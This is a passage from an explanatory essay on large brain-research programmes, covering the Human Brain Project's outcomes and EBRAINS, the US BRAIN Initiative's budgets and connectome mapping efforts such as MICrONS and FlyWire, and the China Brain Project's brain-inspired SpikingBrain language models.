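The official goals changed more slowly. The grant for 2016 to 2018 still mentioned "ultimately" emulating the brain's computational capabilities, but the practical task for those two years was to prepare a research infrastructure. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists the project's seven aims in its last phase, none of which was to simulate a whole human brain. The first was to establish EBRAINS, an online platform of brain data and software, and the second was an atlas of the human brain. The aim related to simulation was to increase "capacity" for modelling the human brain network.

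The HBP opened its six platforms in 2016. Amunts told Scientific American that they were "rather independent" at first, and the project spent much of its last three years combining them into EBRAINS. It also gave outside researchers access to two brain-like computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and ran a programme on the ethics of its research.

### The human brain atlas

Researchers build the atlas from the brains of people who have died. Technicians cut each brain into sections 20 micrometres thick, stain the cell bodies and scan every section. Software assembles the scans into a three-dimensional volume. The density and arrangement of cells vary across the brain, and researchers use these differences to draw borders between areas. They repeat this for several brains because the positions of the borders vary from person to person. The resulting maps give the probability that a particular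 point belongs to a particular area.

By the end of the project, the atlas had maps of more than 200 brain areas. It also included BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly the level of cells. Other layers show the direction of nerve fibres, the density of chemical receptors, and connections estimated from scans of 78 healthy volunteers. The project's researchers used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. They also linked it to gene-activity data from the Allen Institute in Seattle and found that gene-expression changes associated with depression were correlated with changes in part of the frontal cortex.

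The atlas is a substantial work of anatomy, but it is not a connectome, because its sections are hundreds of times too thick for tracing single neurons. Frégnac and Laurent complained in 2014 that atlases are typically static catalogues that do not test function. The HBP's atlas has still been useful as a shared coordinate system that lets laboratories compare their measurements or place the parts of a model.

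The project's models of single brain regions came closest to Markram's original plan. Researchers wrote software that places cells according to microscope images and then generates the connections between them. They used it to build a model with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses of the human CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory. The model has around 8,000 synapses per neuron, far more than Blue Brain's 2015 model, but less than 0.01 percent as many neurons as a human brain.

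### A virtual brain for epilepsy surgery

The HBP's most important medical result uses a much coarser model, which contains no individual neurons. It concerns people whose seizures start in one part of the brain and do not respond to drugs. Surgeons can try to remove that part, the epileptogenic zone, but it is often hard to find. The Epistemonikos registry entry *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2019) puts the success rate of surgery at around 50 percent. EBRAINS gives a slightly better figure, with about 40 percent of patients still having seizures afterwards. Both report little improvement in half a century.

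Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University, and his colleagues developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) to locate the zone more accurately. They build a separate model for each patient:

1. Software divides an MRI scan of the patient's brain into regions, and uses a second type of scan, which follows the diffusion of water along nerve fibres, to estimate how strongly the regions connect.
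2. Each region receives a small set of equations for the average activity of its neurons. One parameter sets how easily the region goes into a seizure.
3. Doctors record the patient's real seizures, both from the scalp and with electrodes inside the brain. An algorithm adjusts the parameters until the simulated seizures start and spread as the recorded ones did.
4. The regions that need the highest excitability to reproduce the recordings are the likely source. The team can then remove regions from the model and see whether the simulated seizures stop.

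The model simulates how seizures spread but does not emulate the patient. A surgeon needs it only to predict where to cut, and it may do that well even with crude biology.

The first evidence came from patients who had already had surgery. Researchers compared the regions the model identified with the tissue surgeons had removed. According to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, an average of about 41 percent of the identified regions were still in place in patients who continued to have seizures, a larger share than in patients whose seizures had stopped. One would expect this difference if the model had found tissue that the surgeons missed. But nobody had gone back to remove those regions, so the comparison could not show that following the model would have helped.

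EPINOV, a clinical trial that started in June 2019, tests this. It has recruited 356 patients at 11 French hospitals. Fabrice Bartolomei of the Timone hospital in Marseille coordinates the trial, and the software company Dassault Systèmes is the industrial partner. According to the entry on trials.co, patients are randomly assigned to two groups. Doctors plan treatment with the model's results for one group and without them for the other. The main measure is how many patients become free of seizures.

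Doctors and patients know which group each patient is in, which could influence treatment and the reporting of seizures. The number of patients also limits how small a difference the trial can detect. Assuming equal groups, surgery for every patient and a seizure-free rate of 50% in the comparison group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Jirsa presented first results on 9 December 2025 at an EBRAINS summit. EBRAINS's *Epinov trial* (2025) calls the outcomes preliminary. The method has reached a proper clinical test, which few brain models have, but these preliminary results do not establish that it makes surgery more successful.

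Other medical work used electrodes and more limited models. A team at EPFL simulated the spinal cords of paralysed patients to design and place implants that stimulate the nerves, and the patients regained some movement of the legs and trunk within a day. Researchers in Amsterdam tested an implant that sends visual patterns directly to the brain. The project's final report describes encouraging tests with a small number of blind people and a future system for patients, while CORDIS goes further and says the implant can restore vision in the blind.

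### Did the project succeed?

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), written for the European Commission's directorate for communications networks and technology, gave the most favourable verdict. The five panel members came from outside the project and stated that the views were their own. But the Commission had paid for the project and had an obvious interest in showing that it had spent its money well. The directorate's head, Roberto Viola, used the foreword to praise the HBP's successes and call for continued investment.

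Pipa and colleagues credit the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields, citing the atlas, the epilepsy models, the brain-like computers and EBRAINS, along with more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. The HBP exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. These targets measure activity and take-up, not whether the project helped neuroscientists understand the brain better.

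The assessment also contains mistakes that give readers reason for caution. It describes the whole €607 million as EU funding and dates the mediation report to 2014, a year too early. The panel also wrote that the EPINOV trial had validated the method's benefit for epilepsy surgery, then noted in the next sentence that the trial's results were still to come.

The panel acknowledged, however, that the human brain is still not fully understood and that linking its smallest scales to behaviour is at an early stage. They also wrote that simulating large models cell by cell takes computing resources that most researchers do not have. In its final report, the project looked to future exascale supercomputers for such work, including the one at Jülich now called JUPITER.

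Critics judged the project by what it had taught them about the brain. Frégnac, who had remained a member, told Scientific American in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." He praised individual applications but saw no attempt to tackle the big problems. Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who had left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and found none. David Hansel, another signatory, said the HBP never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. John Ngai, director of the American BRAIN Initiative, disagreed with this way of judging the project. He thought gathering data without a hypothesis was defensible when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

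Both sides can find support in the original documents. The consortium wrote in 2012 that it would lay the "technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research. Infrastructure was therefore an original goal, not one its leaders invented later to cover a failure, and they delivered it. But Markram had also promised a cellular simulation of the human brain within a decade, which helped to win the flagship, and the HBP did not come close to producing one. The critics' warnings were not too pessimistic either. The most useful results came from anatomy, shared data and models built for a narrow purpose, after the project had stopped organising itself around one enormous simulation.

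### EBRAINS after 2023

The EBRAINS platform launched in 2019 and continued after the project ended. Researchers can open a free account to search for data sets, explore the atlas, run models and apply for time on supercomputers. When the HBP closed, the platform had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. Pipa and colleagues count over 1,029 data sets and 250 models, and report about 1,500 monthly users of the human atlas in 2024. That is a respectable audience for a specialist tool, but these figures do not show how many users made discoveries with it.

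EBRAINS almost lost its funding in March 2023, when the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep the platform running. The Commission reopened the call in June after negotiations. If it had refused again, the fallback was a mixture of private money and support from individual governments. The second application succeeded, and a project called EBRAINS 2.0 began in January 2024 with €38 million to last until 2026. This is less than a third of what the EU paid per year for the HBP, and EBRAINS will need a new source of income when the grant ends. Amunts is now joint chief executive of EBRAINS, and Jirsa is its chief science officer. National centres in 11 countries support users and contribute services.

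## 2013–2026: The US BRAIN Initiative and the mapping of brain wiring

The BRAIN Initiative, short for Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, is an American research programme that pays mainly for tools to record, map and control the activity of neurons. Its founders did not promise to simulate a brain. President Barack Obama announced it on 2 April 2013, about two months after the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project for funding.

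### Instruments before models

Scientists first proposed the project in September 2011 at a London conference organised by Miyoung Chun of the Kavli Foundation, a private science charity. In 2012 Chun, the chemist Paul Alivisatos, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and three colleagues published the proposal in the journal *Neuron*. They wanted to record every spike from every neuron in a circuit, producing what they called a functional connectome. They would start with the roundworm and the fruit fly, move on to zebrafish, mice and a tiny shrew, and study primates and humans last. Large-scale computer modelling would come after the measurements.

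The Americans decided to build new instruments first because the existing ones left a gap in the data. Brain scanners measured the activity of whole regions and electrodes measured single cells, but, as the neuroscientist John Donoghue pointed out, researchers could measure little in between. Blue Brain's modellers had filled similar gaps with estimates.

NIH, the US government's medical research agency, asked a group led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome to plan the initiative. In 2014 the group proposed to spend 2016 to 2020 mostly on developing technology and the following five years on using it to make discoveries, at a total cost of $4.5 billion.

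Some scientists objected to the approach. Donald Stein thought it was a mistake to fund new methods before deciding exactly what to measure, and Ed Vul worried that the programme would take money from individual researchers. Stein's objection resembles the complaint that the Human Brain Project had no hypotheses to test, but it is weaker because laboratories with rival theories can use the same microscope, whereas a simulation built on a wrong theory may be useful to nobody. NIH also awards the money through competitive grants with outside review, so no single laboratory has controlled the programme the way Markram's controlled the European one.

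The recording goal is still far off. Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that recording all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. Microscopists can film about a million neurons at two frames a second, which gives 2 million measurements a second, or one seven-thousandth as many. Mapping has advanced further. In 2023, one NIH-funded network published an atlas of the mouse brain that sorts its cells into more than 5,000 types, and others have mapped wiring.

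### Who pays

Obama initially proposed about $110 million for the initiative: $50 million from DARPA, $40 million from NIH and $20 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, joined later. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Kavli Foundation committed private money.

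NIH soon became the main funder. Its appropriations for the initiative total nearly $5 billion for 2014 to 2026, about twelve times what the EU gave the Human Brain Project. Congress puts a base amount into the budgets of ten NIH institutes. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, added about $1.5 billion for 2017 to 2026, in yearly amounts that vary but were set in advance.

The table's figures come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, except those for 2026, which come from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, a letter from the president of the Society for Neuroscience. US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

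| Fiscal year | Base, $ million | Cures Act, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The 40 percent cut in 2024 began with a decision about the 2023 budget. Because the Cures Act instalment for 2023 was almost $300 million larger than the previous one, Congress could cut the base by $238 million and still increase the total. When the instalment shrank in 2024, as expected, Congress did not restore the base. In the negotiations for 2025, the Senate asked for enough money to return to the 2023 level, The Transmitter reported, but the House did not include it, and the budget fell by another fifth.

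The 2026 budget is a third larger than the 2025 budget, but almost all of the increase was already scheduled under the Cures Act. Congress added only $4 million to the base funding. Researchers may not notice much improvement, because NIH now pays for some grants several years in advance. This could limit the number of grants it awards, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*.

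No Cures Act money is due after 2026. If the base stays at $234 million, the initiative will lose 45 percent of its budget and have about a third of what it had in 2023. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that a group of 150 organisations asked for $468 million for 2027. That would restore the base to its 2022 level.

Congress had not settled NIH's 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. President Trump had asked for a cut of more than 10 percent. The House committee rejected the cut in June and proposed $47.3 billion, slightly more than in 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). COSSA's figures show an increase for only one of the ten BRAIN institutes, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. Even if all of that institute's additional $62 million went to BRAIN,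 it would replace less than a third of the $195 million in expiring Cures Act money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. It proposes $49 billion for NIH (WWNR Radio, *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*). The House and Senate must still agree on a final version. The fiscal year began on 1 October, before Congress had passed any of its regular spending bills (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026).

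### How to make a connectome

NIH lists a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS, which develops methods for mapping wiring, among the large projects it most wants to sustain. Most connectomes so far have come from the same five steps:

1. **Fix.** Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that lock its proteins in place. They stain the cell membranes with heavy metals, which show up in an electron microscope, and harden the tissue in resin.
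2. **Slice.** A machine with a diamond knife cuts the block into sections, often about 40 nanometres thick. A lost or torn section interrupts every axon that crosses it.
3. **Image.** Electron microscopes photograph each section in many overlapping tiles, and software joins the tiles and lines up the sections.
4. **Trace by machine.** An artificial neural network, trained on examples that people have coloured in by hand, predicts which pixels belong to the same cell and follows the cell from section to section. Another network finds the synapses.
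5. **Proofread by hand.** People look for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces (a split) or joined two neurons together (a merge), and correct them.

The third step produces an enormous amount of data. A mouse brain has a volume of about half a cubic centimetre. If each pixel represents a cube of tissue 10 nanometres wide and takes up one byte, the whole brain fills 500 petabytes, about 330 times the memory of the supercomputer that ran IBM's half-trillion-neuron model.

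Proofreading is the slowest step. A merge can give a neuron thousands of synapses from another cell, and a split can cut it off from most of its partners, so a few mistakes can ruin the map of a circuit. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s. Mapping small animals such as flies now costs about $100 per neuron, while proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

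### MICrONS and the search for the brain's algorithms

In 2016, IARPA started MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) with about $100 million to improve AI. Its managers hoped that a detailed look at a cubic millimetre of cortex would reveal the rules by which the brain represents information and learns, and that engineers could turn these rules into algorithms. One of the abilities they wanted was learning from a single example.

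Three institutions divided the MICrONS work on one mouse. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas showed the animal film clips and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into more than 25,000 sections and photographed them. Sebastian Seung's group at Princeton traced the cells by machine. Seung had criticised Blue Brain for guessing its connections. MICrONS let researchers compare measured connections with measured activity in the same tissue.

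The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. The map covers roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. People have proofread only some of the neurons, and that work continues.

One of the papers, by Zhuokun Ding and colleagues, reports that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. The preference remained after the researchers accounted for how close the cells' axons and dendrites came to each other. Another paper found that many inhibitory neurons target particular types of cell. Both results are evidence against wiring a model by geometry alone, as Blue Brain first did.

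MICrONS has done much less for AI. Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task and found that similar units came to connect preferentially with each other, as similar neurons do in the mouse. Removing those connections harmed the networks more than removing random ones. This suggests that the wiring rule is useful, but that engineers don't need to copy it from the mouse brain because ordinary training can produce it.

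In 2019, Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Baylor made the clearest attempt to improve an AI system. They trained an image-recognition network to represent pictures in a way that resembled activity in the mouse's visual cortex. The network became better at recognizing noisy pictures and some that had been altered to fool it. The gain was modest, and it came from recordings of activity, so it did not require the wiring map. No learning algorithm taken from the MICrONS connectome has become a standard part of AI. One reason may be that a connectome does not record how the brain learns, which is what IARPA wanted to know.

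AI has helped neuroscience more than neuroscience has helped AI. Software traced the cells, and another 2025 paper describes an artificial network that was trained on recordings from several mice and predicts how neurons will respond to new films, though it does not emulate their circuit.

### FlyWire

In October 2024, *Nature* published the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain. The FlyWire consortium, led by Seung and the neuroscientist Mala Murthy at Princeton, mapped 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. NIH's BRAIN Initiative paid for much of the work. The images came from Davi Bock's team at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, which had cut a female fly's brain into about 7,000 sections.

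FlyWire used software developed for MICrONS and let scientists, paid tracers and volunteers in many places correct the same map through a web browser. At 20 to 30 minutes per neuron, correcting the whole brain takes 46,000 to 70,000 hours, or 23 to 35 years of full-time work for one person. The consortium estimated 33 person-years.

The researchers sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types, over half of them new to science. They also used a method that predicts which chemical a synapse releases based on its appearance. In tests, it was right for 94 percent of neurons whose chemical was already known. These predictions help modellers decide whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, which electron microscope images do not show directly.

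FlyWire does not include recordings of the same fly's activity, and like other connectomes, it leaves the strength of the connections uncertain. Even so, other groups soon used it to run simulations. A map of a male fly followed in 2026.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

A mouse neuron takes at least 80 times as long to proofread as a fly neuron. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million person-years.

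The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published an estimate of the cost in 2023. According to Schons, it put imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading at $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years. The proofreading estimate works out at $100–300 per neuron, well below the $1,000 that Schons gives as the current price, so Wellcome seems to have assumed that proofreading would become cheaper.

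Schons argues that three recent advances make a complete mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million.

Expansion microscopy could make electron microscopes unnecessary. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that it swells to as much as 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but in tissue expanded 20 times this corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in different colours to identify types of synapse and cell. But tissue that grows 20 times wider takes up 8,000 times the volume, so microscopes would have to scan about four litres of tissue to image a whole mouse brain.

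Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers deliver genes for a set of harmless marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. That is fewer than the neurons in a mouse brain, but a neuron only has to differ from the others nearby. If tracing software loses an axon at a thin or damaged point, it can search for the same barcode on the other side.

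Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of the proofreading of electron microscope images. Its neural network learned the normal shapes of neurons from thousands of examples that people had checked. When the software considers joining two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. Schons writes that the software reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

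The effect of that reduction depends on the starting price:

| Starting price of proofreading, per neuron | All 70 million neurons | With 80 times less work |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (current rodent price) | $70 billion | $875 million |
| $100–300 (implied by Wellcome's total) | $7–21 billion | $88–263 million |

Even at Wellcome's lower price, proofreading alone would use up most or all of a $100 million budget. At PATHFINDER's reported speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. That would cost about $186 million at $25 an hour, the wage implied by paying $1,000 for 40 hours.

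Reaching $100 million therefore requires much cheaper imaging and further savings from barcodes or better software. The savings cannot simply be multiplied, because PATHFINDER works on grey electron microscope images while barcodes need coloured light-microscope images. Later in the same essay, Schons gives a more cautious and more believable estimate for the first mouse connectome, in the "low hundreds of millions", and assumes that software will by then do almost all the proofreading.

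Nobody has yet used any of these methods to map a whole mammalian brain. Researchers still have to show that tissue expands evenly across large volumes, that barcodes reach nearly every neuron, and that automatic tracing stays accurate over axons many millimetres long. NIH's schedule is slower than Schons's. Its BRAIN CONNECTS program, which began in 2023, is meant to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The program's budget depends on appropriations that Congress is still negotiating.

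A finished connectome would also be only part of an emulation. Schons estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain would cost about $1 billion, though the figure could be off by up to a factor of ten. He expects that recording single cells across a whole mammal brain will remain out of reach in the near term. He puts the cost of a human connectome at about $100 billion, 1,000 times his figure for a mouse connectome.

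### What Google gets out of it

Google has worked on connectomics for more than a decade, mostly by supplying software and computing to laboratories with the tissue and microscopes. In 2018 its researchers published a tracing method called flood-filling networks, which starts at a point inside a cell and repeatedly predicts which neighbouring pixels belong to that cell. They used it with Janelia to map about 25,000 neurons in a fly's brain, and with Harvard to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Google also helped an Austrian group trace mouse neurons in expanded tissue under a light microscope. This result supports the case for cheaper imaging, although the sample was far smaller than the MICrONS block.

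Google's most ambitious current project records brain activity and maps wiring in the same larval zebrafish. Researchers from Google, Harvard and Janelia recorded about 70,000 of the fish's neurons during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons says the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and in early 2026 expected the connectome to be finished that year. In March 2025 the team published ZAPBench, a test of how well computer models predict the fish's brain activity.

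The commercial benefit to Google is mostly indirect. The company gets difficult problems for testing machine learning, a scientific reputation and experience with very large data sets. In 2022 its engineers reported that TensorStore, a program they had used to store and process huge brain images, also helped them save the parameters of PaLM, then one of Google's largest language models, during training. Connectomics contributed to AI here through data storage, which required no knowledge of how a brain computes.

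## 2016–2026: The China Brain Project and state support for brain-inspired AI

The China Brain Project is a 15-year state programme of research on the brain, its diseases and computing methods modelled on it. China's legislature approved it in March 2016, but the first large grants came in 2021. Brain-inspired AI was one of its official goals from the start. The American BRAIN Initiative paid mainly for instruments, and brain-like chips were one of the Human Brain Project's six platforms.

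### One body, two wings

In China, brain science became a national priority before AI did. According to NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the policy dates back to a 2006 science plan that listed brain science and cognition among the country's top research priorities. AI first appeared in a ministry notice in July 2015. The major science projects the government announced for 2016 to 2020 included "brain science and brain-inspired research" but not AI. In May 2016 President Xi Jinping publicly endorsed connectomics.

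Chinese scientists had agreed on an outline in 2015, which they called "one body, two wings", according to Yicai Global's *China's 'Brain Project' to Be Unveiled by Year-End*. The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing. The Society for Neuroscience's *The China Brain Project and Chinese Neuroscience Funding* lists the same three objectives and calls basic research the central pillar.

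The plan assumes, as the managers of the American MICrONS project did, that discoveries about the brain will lead to better computers. China's national AI plan of 2017 also endorsed brain-inspired AI as a path towards general AI, according to *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. An earlier CSET report, *China AI Brain Research*, describes a nationwide effort since 2016 to "merge" human and artificial intelligence through brain-inspired AI, connectomics and devices that link brains to computers.

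The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the main state research organisation, leads much of the work with more than 20 of its institutes and partner universities. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist who helped to design the project, directs the academy's centre for brain science and intelligence technology in Shanghai. The academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, led by Xu Bo, is the most prominent body in the computing work. Chinese universities have also built the brain-like chips Tianjic and Darwin, and Fudan University has built a model with as many neurons as a human brain.

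China has also been more willing to experiment on monkeys. This willingness appears in the headline of a 2022 news report reproduced in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)*. European and American planners had both given primates a low priority. Monkeys are much closer to people than flies or mice are, so results from them are more likely to apply to human cognition.

### A late start and a moderate budget

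Poo told Yicai that China would invest about as much as the United States, although nobody had settled the amount. After prolonged planning and debate, the project began in September 2021 with 59 projects and about 3.2 billion yuan, an average of 54 million yuan (about $8 million) per project, according to Peking University's *China Brain Project*. The 2022 news report gives a budget of 5 billion yuan ($746 million) for the whole five-year plan and says more money is expected under later plans.

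That comes to about $150 million a year over the five years from 2021 to 2025, roughly three times what the EU paid per year for the Human Brain Project but far less than Poo had expected. Congress gave the BRAIN Initiative about $2 billion in the four years from 2022 to 2025.

Only part of the China Brain Project's funding goes to brain-inspired AI. The first 59 projects cover five research directions, including the principles of cognition and the disorders that impair it. In one project, Chongqing Medical University and nine partner institutions study how the brain ages.

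The state also supports the field through other budgets. Huairou Science City's *The Transdisciplinary Platform of Brain Functional Connectome and Brain-inspired Intelligence* (2024) describes a 32,000-square-metre research centre near Beijing, which the Institute of Automation shares with the academy's Institute of Biophysics. The centre cost 361 million yuan, about a ninth of the China Brain Project's first-phase budget, and is part of the academy's own infrastructure plan.

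The $746 million came under a five-year plan that ended in 2025, but the project runs to 2030, so its remaining work falls under the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030).

### Turning a language model into SpikingBrain

In September 2025 researchers at the Institute of Automation published SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that can represent their internal signals as spikes. The listed funders included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national science foundation and the city of Beijing, but not the China Brain Project, although the work closely matches that project's computing goal.

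A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which use a step called attention to compare each token with every earlier one. An input of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons each time the model applies this step, and doubling the input quadruples the work. The model also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory.

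Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, did not train a model from nothing. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, and converted it in five steps:

1. In half of the layers, they limited attention to a window of about 4,000 recent tokens. An input of a million tokens then needs about 4 billion comparisons.
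2. In the other half, they installed linear attention, which compresses everything the model has read into a table of fixed size.
3. They copied Qwen's existing parameters into the new layers and trained the model on about 150 billion more tokens, first in stretches of 8,000 tokens, then 32,000 and finally 128,000.
4. They trained it on about 1.15 million examples of general knowledge, dialogue and step-by-step reasoning.
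5. They converted the signals entering its main calculations into spike counts and stored the parameters as 8-bit whole numbers. This step needed only 128 samples of text and about an hour and a half on one processor.

Linear attention updates its table with every token:

S_t = g_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_t

o_t = q_t S_t

S_t is the table after token t. The vector v_t holds the content the token adds, k_t determines where in the table it goes, and g_t sets how much of the old table remains. The model uses q_t to read the result, o_t. Because the table never grows, each new token takes the same amount of computation and memory, however long the text is. But the model can lose exact details from early in a long text, a weakness Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

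The team compares the table to human memory, which also keeps a compressed record and updates it. The analogy is loose, because other engineers had already developed linear attention to reduce computation, and the equations don't depend on any brain measurements.

The spikes come from a simplified version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The team removed the leak and let the threshold vary with the signals:

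threshold = (average size of the signals) / c

spike count = signal / threshold, rounded to a whole number

The constant c sets the balance between accuracy and the number of spikes. If the signals have an average size of 0.8 and c is 2, the threshold is 0.4. A signal of 2.1 divided by 0.4 is 5.25, which rounds to 5 spikes, and the next calculation treats the signal as 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. A signal of 0.15 rounds to zero spikes.

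To save time, the model can encode the count in binary. Five is 101 in binary, so it takes two spikes over three steps worth 1, 2 and 4. Negative signals produce negative spikes. A suitable chip could then replace multiplications with additions and do nothing when there is no spike.

Real neurons do not fire negative spikes, and the binary code comes from computer arithmetic. On an ordinary processor, the procedure amounts to rounding, known as quantisation, which AI engineers commonly use to make models cheaper to run. SpikingBrain is therefore brain-inspired in only a weak sense. It contains no connectome and no biological learning rule, and its creators did not set out to simulate or emulate a brain.

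They trained both models on hundreds of C550 processors from the Chinese company MetaX. The training ran for more than two weeks without interruption and used 23.4 percent of the processors' theoretical speed, compared with 25.8 percent for the same set-up on NVIDIA's A800. Training on Chinese processors may be the most valuable result for the Chinese government, because US export controls limit which NVIDIA chips Chinese laboratories can buy, but that value does not depend on the models' use of spikes.

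### What the conversion gained and lost

The speed-up depends heavily on the length of the text and the equipment:

| Comparison with the ordinary model | Hardware | Length in tokens | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, time until the first token of the answer | NVIDIA H100 | 1 million | 26.5 times |
| 7B model, time until the first token of the answer | NVIDIA H100 | 4 million | Over 100 times (extrapolated) |
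| 7B model, running | MetaX C550 | 128,000 | 1.41 or 2.75 times, depending on the software |
| 7B model, training | MetaX C550 | 128,000 | 5.36 times |
| 1B model, writing a long output | Intel desktop processor | 256,000 | 15.39 times |

The first four rows compare SpikingBrain with Qwen2.5, and the last compares a smaller version with Meta's Llama 3.2. The figure of over 100 times is an estimate, though the paper's abstract does not label it as one. The team could not test Qwen on 4 million tokens, so they extended a curve from shorter inputs. The measured figure of 26.5 times does not come from the model's design alone, because the two models also used different methods to pass data between processors.

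These gains all come from the forms of attention that need less computation, not from spikes. Pan and colleagues explain that ordinary processors cannot take full advantage of sparse spikes. At 128,000 tokens, SpikingBrain ran about as fast as or faster than Mistral, a conventional model that also uses a sliding window.

Most of the loss of quality came from changing the attention mechanism. The scores below are percentages measured before the conversion to spikes. The two SpikingBrain models were tested with different software, so each has its own Qwen score for comparison.

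| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, second software | SpikingBrain-76B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, English) | 74.2 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge, Chinese) | 81.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 81.6 | 69.8 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 72.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

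The smaller model lost 8 to 12 points on the three broad knowledge tests. The larger one keeps ordinary attention in a few layers and uses about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters for each token. It recovered most of the loss but still scored slightly below Qwen on every test, while using more parameters per token.

Converting the models to spikes then lowered their scores a little further. On a separate set of seven tests, the average fell from 70.0 to 68.8 percent for the smaller model and from 73.0 to 71.3 percent for the larger.

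These tests do not show how well the model handles the very long texts on which it is fastest, and a fast answer about a text of 4 million tokens has little value if it misses the relevant sentence. The team trained the model on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, and its main test of long documents used inputs of at most 32,000 tokens for the larger model.

The paper's 97.7 percent energy reduction is still theoretical, because the model did not run on a brain-like chip. Each signal produced 1.13 spikes on average, and adding an 8-bit number takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one operation would take about 0.034 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for the usual 16-bit calculation. Pan and colleagues warn that their estimate assumes ideal hardware.

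### The 2026 successor

In April 2026 the same laboratory released a second version with about 5 billion parameters, described in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The team converted it from Alibaba's newer Qwen3-4B using only 14 billion tokens. It restores exact attention in a quarter of its attention layers, but applies it only to selected blocks of text. The model kept more than 95 percent of Qwen's average score on general tests.

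The reported speed-up at 4 million tokens is tenfold, far below the first version's extrapolated figure. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the models and methods differ, but the smaller one is easier to believe. At 512,000 tokens, the model began its answer 4.5 times sooner than Qwen but then produced each token only 1.12 times as fast, so nearly all of the benefit comes from reading long inputs faster.

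This time the researchers trained on American chips, NVIDIA A100s. The training took less than 7,000 processor-hours in total, including the time for a version that handles images. The researchers say 32 of the chips could do the work within nine days.

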